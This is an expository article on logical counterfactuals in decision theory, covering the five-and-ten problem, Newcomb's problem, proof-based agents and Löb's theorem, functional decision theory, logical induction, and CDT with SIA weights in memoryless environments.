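# Logical Counterfactuals in Decision Theory: Reference Classes and Learning from Logically Prior Experience

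## Why a deterministic agent needs logical counterfactuals

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a logical or mathematical fact were different. For example, suppose a computer program with no random parts and no input prints 10. That output follows logically from its code, so the claim "if it had printed 5, its owner would have lost money" supposes something logically impossible. Such claims arise in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, when the agent is itself treated as a program. Choosing well requires comparing what would happen under each available action, but a fixed program in a fixed situation takes only one of them.

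Researchers have worked on the problem since about 2009, many of them on the web forum LessWrong or at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), both members of MIRI, asked how to construct the imagined world in which a deterministic part of the environment does something other than what it actually does. They wanted an exact definition of "the best available action" for cruder methods to approximate, and they found that neither of the two main decision theories supplied one.

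### The agent as a program

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, stated the problem using two deterministic programs. A() returns an action, and U() calls A() and returns the payoff. A() can read the source code of both. Since U() takes no input, its value is a constant, and *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) discusses how odd this makes the agent's task. An engineer's control problem has a variable to set and a formula for how the outcome depends on it, whereas this agent has only a number that it wants to be large but that the code already determines.

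The idea behind this setting goes back to Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai's agent knows its own source code S, receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. The immediate consequence of returning Y is that every program that runs S on X gets Y back. The choice also has consequences for programs that never run S but run different code that always gives the same output. Dai called these the logical consequences of the choice, and treated the physical universe as another program that contains S. A prediction of the agent can therefore affect U() in the same way as the agent's own act.

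### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill from a table. In code, the agent's choice is A() and its payoff is U(), which returns 10 if A() returns 10, and 5 if A() returns 5. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, uses this as its central example. The agent should obviously take the $10, but even in this simple case it is hard to define what "if A() were 5, U() would be 5" means in a way that lets a program reach that conclusion.

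Logic's standard "if", the material implication, is true whenever its first half is false or its second half is true. Suppose A() returns 10. Then "if A() = 5 then U() = 5" is true, but only because A() = 5 is false. For the same reason, "if A() = 5 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 5 then U() = 1,000,000" are also true. The problem is worse if the agent returns 5, because then "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 5 then U() = 5" are both true. An agent that compared these two true statements would take the $5, and agents that search for proofs of such implications can end up doing this.

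An agent could also evaluate its options with conditional probability, where the probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. But a coherent probability distribution gives every logical truth probability 1, so an agent that knows its own code and uses such a distribution is already certain of its action. If that action is taking the $10, the event "A() = 5" has probability 0, and the probability of any payoff given that event is 0/0, which is undefined.

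A common reply is that no real agent is so certain. It may know its source code perfectly and still not know whether its hardware will fail, so the probability is small rather than zero and the division goes through. Whether the result is any use is another matter. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, then, it is probably broken, and many bad things follow from being broken. So it keeps left, for a reason that has nothing to do with where the right-hand path leads. This is a spurious counterfactual: a belief about an untaken action that nothing ever refutes, because the agent never takes the action. (Forcing the agent to try every action now and then would supply the missing evidence, though with difficulties of its own.)

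People choosing between $5 and $10 take the $10. Someone who is certain to do so may give an absurd answer when asked what would happen if they took the $5, such as that they would have to be blind. The absurdity is harmless because it concerns the worse option. A formal agent can get stuck in the opposite position, where it is about to take the $5, knows this, and has absurd expectations about the $10. Demski and Garrabrant also offer an explanation of why the problem looks so trivial on paper. Someone who writes down a decision problem and then tries out various agents in it has already divided the universe into a place for the agent and everything else. An agent inside the problem has to make that division itself, which is most of the difficulty.

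### What ordinary counterfactuals have that these lack

Even everyday counterfactuals are hard to analyse. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of a dry match in a room with oxygen. When we imagine striking the match, we keep the fact that there is oxygen but not the fact that the match stayed unlit. In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the puzzle of how to decide which facts to keep, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), most theorists now look to context for the answer. But we can at least imagine someone striking the match without logical contradiction.

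Causal models make this precise for actions. One draws a graph of what causes what, cuts the links from the agent's action back to its causes, sets the action to the one under consideration and works out what changes downstream. This works because the rest of the graph can hold without those links. A program's output has no such link to cut. It follows logically from the code, so one cannot change the output while keeping both the code and arithmetic the same. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would have to be violated and how the violation would affect other algorithms, and they grant that the question may have no meaningful answer.

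The standard philosophical account doesn't help much either. In Robert Stalnaker's analysis, "if P were true, Q would be true" holds if Q is true in the nearest possible world where P is true, and it holds automatically if there is no such world. There is no possible world where A() is 5, so every claim that starts with "if A() were 5" counts as true, just as it does under material implication.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

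Unlike the five-and-ten problem, Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, involves a predictor. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. Beforehand, the predictor put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Her predictions are right 99% of the time, the figure that *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses.

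| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the action with the highest expected utility, conditional on taking that action. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected value of taking both is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box, and would do so at any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

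An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. If p is the probability that the box is full, taking one box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is, so a CDT agent takes both.

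The two sides have argued about this for half a century. One-boxers point out that they end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, defenders of CDT answer that the problem rewards irrationality: it may be wise to cultivate a one-boxing disposition in advance, and still irrational to give up $1,000 once the boxes are filled. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor considers only what the agent will do, not how it reasons, so any agent can collect the million by predictably taking one box. That seems a fair answer to the charge of rewarding irrationality, but it doesn't rescue EDT, which gives bad advice in another case. Suppose that a lesion causes both a fondness for smoking and, almost always, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Standard EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking would be bad news, although abstaining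 doesn't prevent the cancer. Some refinements of EDT recommend smoking, but they also recommend taking both boxes.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Dai's post, says to choose the policy that looks best before any observation, and then follow it. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each observation, and the policy with the highest expected utility at that early point is *ex ante* optimal. To see how UDT handles Newcomb's problem, make the predictor perfect and write the whole thing as a program, with 1 for one box and 2 for both:

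```
U():
    if A() = 1, box = 1,000,000; otherwise box = 0
    if A() = 1, return box
    if A() = 2, return box + 1,000
```

A() is the prediction in the first line and the action in the others. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* notes that anyone can derive from the text of U() alone that A() = 1 yields 1,000,000 and A() = 2 yields 1,000. UDT compares the two results and takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither influences the other, but if we imagine one giving a different answer to 6288 + 1048, we should not imagine the other still displaying 7336.

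Being updateless matters when the agent can observe something before it chooses. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 when it sees the million. An agent that updates on seeing the million before deciding what to do will take both boxes. If the agent instead settled on its policy beforehand, it will leave the $1,000, and so the predictor will have put in the million.

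But UDT relies more heavily on logical counterfactuals than its rivals do. As long as nobody has worked out what A() returns, the payoff from "A() = 2" can be derived only from the text of U(). Once someone has worked out that A() returns 1, "A() = 2" is a false statement and implies any payoff. Dai left this problem to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", his placeholder for some way of forming beliefs about the consequences of a choice before the answer is known.

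### Uncertainty about logical facts

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) begins with a computer whose algorithm is known but whose output isn't. Reasoning alone can't reveal the output if it depends on a coin toss that nobody in the room saw, but it can if the computer is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for the second kind of uncertainty. If the digit is 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so the rules of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure that the digit is 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

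A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time by treating them as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. Each day the algorithm posts prices, while a slow deductive process adds to the stock of proved theorems. Traders, which are simple betting programs, place orders based on the price history. The time a trader takes to produce its orders may grow only polynomially with the number of days.

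Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share a day. If the proof arrives on day t, the trader has risked at most 50 cents × t by then. Each share it buys afterward brings a sure profit of 50 cents, so its total profit grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market when its possible losses are limited but its possible winnings are not, where an outcome is possible if the theorems proved so far don't rule it out. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

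"Logical Induction" proves that computable logical inductors exist by showing how to construct one. For any single trader, there are prices at which it makes no trade. The construction therefore combines more and more traders into one over time, and each day it sets prices at which the combined trader has no worthwhile trade. Such prices are guaranteed to exist only if each trader's orders change continuously with prices. Without this condition, the sentence "this sentence's price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because traders would buy it below 50 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or above, when it is false.

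Prices are useful for decision theory because they can become accurate before proofs are found. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on input n would prove that its output is one of the three, but the run might not finish until long after day n. A trader betting on the pattern could profit if prices stayed well below $1, so for large n the price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is already close to $1 on day n. Where no efficiently computable pattern exists, prices settle at the frequency with which such sentences are true, such as 10% for "the nth digit of π is a 7". These guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical.

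An agent that is still deliberating has not yet computed A(), so a logical inductor can give "A() = 5" a price above zero, which avoids the 0/0. The cosmic-ray difficulty remains in a new form. The agent needs the conditional probability of "U() = 5" given "A() = 5", which is the price of "A() = 5 and U() = 5" divided by the price of "A() = 5". Traders make or lose money on sentences that deduction settles. As the agent becomes sure that it will take the $10, both prices fall towards zero, and a trader loses almost no money by getting their ratio wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues list sensible answers to questions about impossible suppositions among the things a good reasoner should provide. Mathematicians often give such answers, for example when they say that if Fermat's last theorem had failed, there would have been non-modular elliptic curves. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear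 whether their own algorithm gives them.

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) instead rejects the question, arguing that, strictly speaking, it makes no sense to suppose that a function returns b when it returns a. It proposes that the agent erase some of what it knows about itself until several actions are consistent with what it still knows. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent would forget everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability between 0 and 1, and would then see that 0 is best. But the proposal has no general rule for which knowledge to erase or how closely the imagined agent must resemble the real one. The other approaches have much the same gaps.

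An agent that always takes the $5 has never seen itself take the $10. To get evidence about that action, it might sometimes try it, or it might look to other decisions, including simulated ones, that are similar enough to its own to count. But trying an action to see what happens can lead to losses much greater than $5.

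## 2010 to 2015: counterfactuals from proof search

The early formal proposals replaced imagined worlds with proofs. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, the agent A() searches for machine-checkable proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form "if A() = a then U() = u". It then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Such a sentence is vacuously true for any action the agent won't take, whatever the payoff, so one might expect the agent to prove arbitrary payoffs for those actions.

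If the search is long enough, the agent will not prove two different payoffs for an action it doesn't take. Suppose it takes action 1 but has proved two different payoffs for action 2. U() returns only one number, so the two proofs together show that A() is not 2. From this the agent could prove that action 2 yields any payoff, including one higher than action 1's. It would have found that higher payoff and taken action 2, which contradicts the supposition.

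The weak point is the length limit. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* points out that nothing in U() determines what the limit should be. Without a limit, an agent still has to stop searching at some point, and it may stop at a spurious proof before it reaches the genuine one.

### How a valid proof leads to the $5

The trouble comes from a theorem about Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Write PA ⊢ φ for "PA proves φ", and □φ for the sentence of arithmetic which states that PA proves φ. Löb's theorem is:

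If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

If PA can prove that a sentence would be true if it were provable, then PA can prove the sentence. Some sentences about an agent that acts on proofs are of this kind, because a proof that the agent will do something can lead the agent to do it.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, applies the theorem to the five-and-ten problem. For each bill, his agent goes through a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one that it can prove. Suppose it tries 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill, and that PA can prove facts about this search order. The derivation then runs as follows, with steps 2 to 5 reasoning inside PA:

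1. The text of U() gives PA ⊢ A() = 5 → U() = 5, and the agent finds this proof.
2. Suppose □(A() = 5). A() returns only one value, so □(A() ≠ 10).
3. A false premise implies anything, so □(A() = 10 → U() = 0).
4. The agent tries 0 first for the $10 bill, so it finds this proof and records a payoff of 0.
5. It compares 5 with 0 and returns 5.
6. Steps 2 to 5 show that PA ⊢ □(A() = 5) → A() = 5.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A() = 5.

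If PA proves only truths, the agent does take the $5. Steps 2 and 3 now hold without any supposition, so PA proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", and the agent acts on that proof. Every sentence in the chain is true, and this conditional is true because A() never returns 10.

Step 4 depends on the search order. If it worked for every order, the same argument would also prove A() = 10, and PA would be inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen shows that, leaving ties aside, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 bill is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5 bill. If it had tried 7 first for the $10 bill, it would have taken the $10.

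A proof search can find a spurious proof first even if nobody chose its order with that aim. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) considers an agent that acts on any valid proof that one action is best. Suppose U() runs a long computation before it pays out the 10. A genuine proof that the $10 is better has to include every step of that computation, but a spurious proof in favour of the $5 can leave it out and so may be much shorter. A search that favours short proofs would then find the spurious one first. If the long computation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right action for the wrong reason.

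### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these problems with Slepnev, proposed that before comparing any payoffs, the agent should immediately take any action it can prove it will not take. This became known as the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the agent never finds such a proof. If PA proved A() ≠ 10, for example, the agent would return 10, and PA would have proved a falsehood.

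The rule breaks the derivation after step 2. Once □(A() ≠ 10) holds, the agent takes the $10 without comparing payoffs, so PA can no longer show that a proof of A() = 5 would make the agent return 5, and Löb's theorem no longer applies. The rule also prevents PA from proving wrong payoffs in general. PA already proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" from the text of U(). If it also proved "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", it could conclude that A() ≠ 10, which the rule makes unprovable.

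To apply the rule without a limit on proof length, the agent must establish that no proof of A() ≠ 10 exists, and no ordinary search can do that in finite time. "A model of UDT with a halting oracle" therefore gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. The oracle can also determine whether a sentence is provable, because a program can search for a proof of the sentence and stop when it finds one.

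An agent with an oracle can do without an explicit chicken rule, but only if it searches in the right order, which in effect builds the rule in. Benson-Tilsen's agent has an oracle and can still end up with the $5. The safe order starts with the best payoff on the list and checks whether each action provably leads to it. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, PA would also prove that this action leads to the best payoff. The agent would then take either that action, which contradicts the proof, or another action that provably leads to the best payoff and, because the agent takes it, really does. Benson-Tilsen shows that only this kind of order guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are.

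*From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) writes out an agent of this type and translates it into provability logic, which studies the □ symbol on its own. Let *a* stand for "the agent takes the better of two actions" and *u* for "the payoff is 10". By the agent's code, *a* holds exactly if □(*a* → *u*), and by the environment's code, *u* holds exactly if *a* does. Substituting the second condition into the first shows that *a* holds exactly if □(*a* → *a*). Since *a* → *a* is trivially provable, the agent takes the better action. An ordinary computer can work out what the imaginary agent would do in problems of this form with finitely many actions and outcomes.

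Benson-Tilsen isn't happy with the chicken rule, even though his result suggests that agents like these can't avoid it. The rule works by keeping the agent ignorant of its own action, and an agent that could edit its code might delete the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over neatly to probabilities. The obvious version, "take any action that has probability 0", may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

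A more basic worry is that an implication can be wrong as a counterfactual even if nobody can prove its premise false. Some participants had hoped to recognise spurious implications by the lengths of their proofs, but *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an example that counts against this. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. PA is consistent, so intuitively action 1 would pay 10. Yet PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 pays 10. PA then also proves that the agent takes action 1, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, in which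 case action 1 pays 0. Since PA is consistent, the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. PA cannot prove that the agent avoids action 1, so the chicken rule would never be triggered.

### Soares and Fallenstein's two formalizations

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) compares the proof-based approach with a graph-based one. The test case is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent reasons as it does in Newcomb's problem. Defecting gets it 1 more whatever its twin does, so it defects, and so does the twin. But the two agents cannot act differently, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each and 1 each.

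The graphical version adds a node for the algorithm A() to an ordinary causal graph, with arrows to both players' actions. To evaluate cooperation, one sets that node to "cooperate". Both players then cooperate, and the agent gets 2. Setting the node to "defect" gives the agent 1. The comparison correctly favors cooperation, but only because someone drew the right graph. An agent would have to build the graph from a description of the world in terms of transistors or atoms, and recognize its own algorithm even if the twin's code were in another programming language or deliberately scrambled. It would also have to handle opponents that aren't exact copies. If an opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the graph needs an additional source of randomness. Programs that never refer to the agent but correlate with it, or that rely on a rough model of it,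 are harder still. Soares and Fallenstein have no rule for how a change at the agent's node should affect these programs.

The proof-based version needs no graph. It takes the code of the environment and the agent, goes through the outcomes from best to worst, and returns the first action that PA proves leads to the outcome being considered. In the twin dilemma, it starts with the payoff of 3. Neither action provably leads to 3, because the twin always makes the same choice. It then tries 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to it, and cooperates. Any proof about the outcome has to account for every copy of the agent, so the agent doesn't need to locate the copies separately. The procedure needs a halting oracle, which Soares and Fallenstein accept in a definition that isn't meant to be run.

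Soares and Fallenstein are less willing to accept the procedure's results for other agents. Suppose High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the agent is a program that always returns Low. PA easily proves that this program doesn't return Med, and therefore that if it did, the payoff would be 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it reports Med as the program's best option. The procedure is safe when applied to itself, for the same reason that the best-first search order is safe, but that reason doesn't apply to other programs. "What a reduction of 'could' could look like" had already warned in 2010 that its method explained only an agent's counterfactuals about itself. The right answer for the constant program isn't obvious. In the longer *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent at all.

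The proof-based version also gives no recommendation when chance leaves the outcome of each action unprovable, or when PA is too weak to settle the matter, as may happen if other agents are searching for proofs about this one. Even when the agent finds all the proofs, it can do poorly. In one game, the agent and a human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. Each receives that number of dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human, who knows only that the agent is a very good predictor, writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so it earns less than the human because it is the better predictor.

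### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares build on the graphical approach. Their functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and to choose the output that leads to the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on it. A scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris displays also subjunctively depends on the function the calculator computes. If that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours merely match, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if someone had bought a green one in Paris.

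FDT requires that when an agent imagines choosing differently, it changes all the things that subjunctively depend on its decision function and nothing else. In Newcomb's problem the prediction changes with the choice, so the agent takes one box. The smoking lesion doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision, so the risk of cancer stays the same and the agent smokes. In symbols, with V for the payoff, CDT and FDT choose the action a that maximises:

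- CDT: E[V | do(act = a)]
- FDT: E[V | do(output of the decision function = a)]

Here "do" means setting a variable by hand in a causal model. To know what depends on a function's output, the agent needs a graph of logical as well as causal dependence. Soares and Fallenstein had no general way to construct such a graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer one. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the graph as an input to the theory, and call working out its structure from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

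They also consider avoiding impossible suppositions by having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, which involves no contradiction. But Newcomb's predictor has modelled the function that the agent actually uses. For the prediction to change, the agent must imagine the predictor treating the actual function as though it gave the substitute's answers, which is again an impossible supposition.

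Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason this way about unproved conjectures. Their example is less helpful for an agent that already knows what it will do, which is the case that caused problems for proof search.

### What nobody knows how to measure

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, state the remaining gap more exactly. A mechanised graph gives each variable a parent that represents the mechanism behind it. For a decision, this parent is the agent's decision rule. They describe FDT as a form of CDT that changes the rule instead of the single act, and treats that change as logical rather than physical. In the twin dilemma, a logical change to how one agent's source code compiles applies everywhere that code is compiled, so it affects both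 agents, while a physical change would affect only the first.

MacDermott and colleagues then ask where an agent could get the probabilities that each theory needs. An EDT agent can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they saw, did and received. A CDT agent can run a randomised trial, assigning actions to such agents at random from outside the system so that no predictor could have foreseen the assignments. An FDT agent would need a trial that changes what an algorithm returns wherever it runs, and nobody knows how to run such a trial or infer its result from other data. MacDermott and colleagues call this an epistemic problem because they cannot say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could learn the probabilities it needs.

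As a substitute, they suggest an updateless version of EDT, based on how well each decision rule has done, without conditioning on the agent's current observation. This requires only observed frequencies. They think it differs from FDT only on problems such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider poorly defined. But to use such frequencies, an agent must decide which other agents are similar enough and which problems count as the same, and it needs cases of someone taking each action available to it.

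## 2016: memoryless Cartesian environments

Under FDT, an agent considers what would happen if its algorithm returned something else wherever it runs. Changing a single run is easier to make sense of. Suppose Newcomb's predictor makes her prediction by running the agent's program. The agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated, and if it is simulated, its action has an ordinary causal effect on what goes into the box. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor, 2016) builds a general model around this idea. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proved that CDT can endorse the *ex ante* optimal policy in every problem of this kind, provided the agent correctly weights its occurrences, which are the points, real or simulated, at which its policy supplies an action.

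### The model

A memoryless Cartesian environment has eight parts:

- the states that the environment can be in
- the actions open to the agent
- the observations that the agent can receive
- the state s₀ in which the process starts
- a transition function t, where t(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′
- an observation function m, where m(s) is what the agent sees in state s
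- the terminal states, at which the process ends
- a utility function u, which gives the value of each terminal state

In each round the agent observes m(s) and takes an action according to its policy, and the environment moves to a new state. The policy π(a | o) gives the probability of taking action a on observation o. It cannot depend on earlier observations or actions, hence "memoryless". "Cartesian" alludes to Descartes's separation of the mind from the physical world, because the agent interacts with its environment only through observations and actions. Taylor also assumes that the expected number of rounds is finite from any state and under any policy.

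The transition function t covers every action in every state, including actions that the policy never takes. The model therefore specifies what would happen if the agent took one of those actions, and the 0/0 of the five-and-ten problem never comes up. This is convenient, but it assumes a lot, because whoever writes down t has already specified the consequences of each action, which the proof-searching agents were trying to derive from the text of U().

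### Newcomb's problem with a simulated agent

Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor has three states in which the agent acts. The process starts in Sim, where the predictor runs the agent's program, and then moves to the real choice, where the opaque box is either full or empty. The agent sees the same thing in all three states.

| State | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sim | go to Full | go to Empty |
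| Full | end with $1,000,000 | end with $1,001,000 |
| Empty | end with $0 | end with $1,000 |

Every run contains one simulated occurrence and one real one, so the agent gives each a probability of one half. If it is in Sim, taking one box leaves the real agent $1,000,000 better off, whatever the real agent goes on to do. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, a calculation that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, also give. A CDT agent with these beliefs takes one box. It never has to suppose that its program returns something other than what it returns. It asks only what this one occurrence would cause, while the other occurrence goes on following the policy. (Since utility belongs to the terminal states, the simulated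 agent cares about the real payout as much as the real agent does. A simulated agent that cared only about itself would have no reason to take one box.)

Cooper and colleagues model an imperfect predictor, who is right 75% of the time, by having her simulate the agent half of the time and otherwise toss a fair coin to decide whether to fill the box. By the same construction, a predictor who is right 99% of the time simulates the agent 98% of the time. The expected number of simulated occurrences is then 0.98, and the number of real ones is 1. With these numbers as weights, one-boxing comes out ahead by 0.98 × $1,000,000 − 1 × $1,000 = $979,000. This equals the difference between the $990,000 and $11,000 that EDT calculates for one-boxing and two-boxing.

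When both boxes are transparent, the predictor has to show the simulated agent a full box, so Sim and Full now look alike while Empty looks different. An agent that sees the million can't be sure it is in Full. It may be in Sim, where leaving the $1,000 causes the predictor to put the million in the real box. If its policy is to leave the $1,000 when it sees the million and take both boxes when it doesn't, then on seeing the million, sticking to the policy is better in expectation than taking both boxes by 0.5 × $999,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,000. This agent updates on what it sees and still does what UDT recommends.

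Taylor mentions counterfactual mugging as another problem that fits the memoryless Cartesian framework. A predictor tosses a coin. On tails she asks the agent for money, and on heads she pays it a larger sum if it would have paid on tails. If she learns what the agent would do by simulating the request, an agent that hears the request may be in the simulation, where agreeing to pay earns the larger sum.

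### Values, visit frequencies and SIA weights

To state the general result, Taylor defines four quantities, all of which depend on the policy π:

- **V(s)**, the value of a state, is the expected utility of starting in s and following π. For a terminal state it is u(s). For any other state it is the sum over actions of π(a | m(s)) × Q(s, a).
- **Q(s, a)** is the expected utility of taking action a in state s this once and following π afterwards. It is the sum over next states of t(s′ | s, a) × V(s′).
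- **F(s)**, the visit frequency, is the expected number of times that the agent is in s during one run.
- **SIA(s | o)** is F(s) if the agent sees o in state s, and 0 otherwise.

V(s₀) is the policy's *ex ante* expected utility. The weights come from the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which an agent that doesn't know which occurrence it is weights each possible situation by the expected number of its occurrences there. Taylor doesn't divide the weights by their sum to turn them into probabilities, because an observation that never comes up under π has weights of zero, and the division would give 0/0. The division wouldn't change how actions compare, because for a given policy it would scale all their values by the same amount.

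A policy π is locally optimal if, for each observation o, every action a it takes with positive probability maximises the sum over states s of SIA(s | o) × Q(s, a). So a CDT agent that uses SIA weights, and expects to follow π at all its other occurrences, has no reason to depart from π at this one. The condition tests a given policy but doesn't provide a way to find one, since the weights and Q both change with the policy. The same is true of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. As in a Nash equilibrium, the agent may randomise only between equally good actions.

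### Why every *ex ante* optimal policy passes the test

The theorem is that every *ex ante* optimal policy is locally optimal. To prove it, suppose that a policy π is not locally optimal. Then for some observation o, π sometimes takes action a although another action b has a higher weighted value. We move a small probability ε from a to b on observation o, leave the rest of π unchanged, and calculate how fast V(s₀) changes as ε increases from zero.

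1. Let D(s) be the rate at which V(s) changes. For a terminal state, D(s) = 0.
2. For any other state, V(s) adds up products of a probability and a Q value. By the product rule, D(s) has one part that comes from the changed probabilities and another that comes from changes in the values of later states. The first part is G(s) = Q(s, b) − Q(s, a) if the agent sees o in s, and 0 if it doesn't. The other part is the expected value of D at the next state under π.
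3. So D(s) is G(s) plus the expected D of the next state, which is G there plus the expected D of the state after that, and so on until the process ends. D(s₀) is therefore the expected total of G over all the states that the agent visits.
4. The agent visits each state F(s) times on average, so D(s₀) is the sum over states of SIA(s | o) × [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)].
5. This sum is positive, because b has the higher weighted value. A small enough ε therefore raises V(s₀), and π was not *ex ante* optimal.

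CDT gets this right even though it imagines changing only one occurrence with observation o, while a change of policy affects them all. When ε is small, the change seldom alters even one action in a run, and the chance that it alters two is of the order of ε², which is negligible beside ε. To a first approximation, then, the effect of changing all the occurrences is the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. That sum has to count each occurrence as often as it comes up, which is what SIA does. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, explain the same fact by saying that a single CDT deviation captures the linear part of a small change made everywhere.

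### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) had already proved a version of the theorem in Taylor's post. Their paper, *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, covers problems in which a player forgets things. Their main example is a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The second highway exit takes him home, which is worth 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he misses both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

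Always exiting gives him 0 and always continuing gives him 1. He does better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so his expected utility is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Randomising can help only if the agent is absent-minded, meaning that a single run can bring it to the same observation more than once. Otherwise, some deterministic policy is at least as good as any random one.

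Suppose the driver can't randomise, so he planned to continue. At an intersection, he reasons that he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, compared with 1 for continuing. He now wants to change his plan, although he always knew he would reach an intersection and his preferences haven't changed. The problem remains if he can randomise. If his plan is p = 2/3, he assigns a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that if he can now choose a new p for the rest of the trip, he will choose 1/3. The only plan he would never want to revise in this way is p = 4/9, which is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19.

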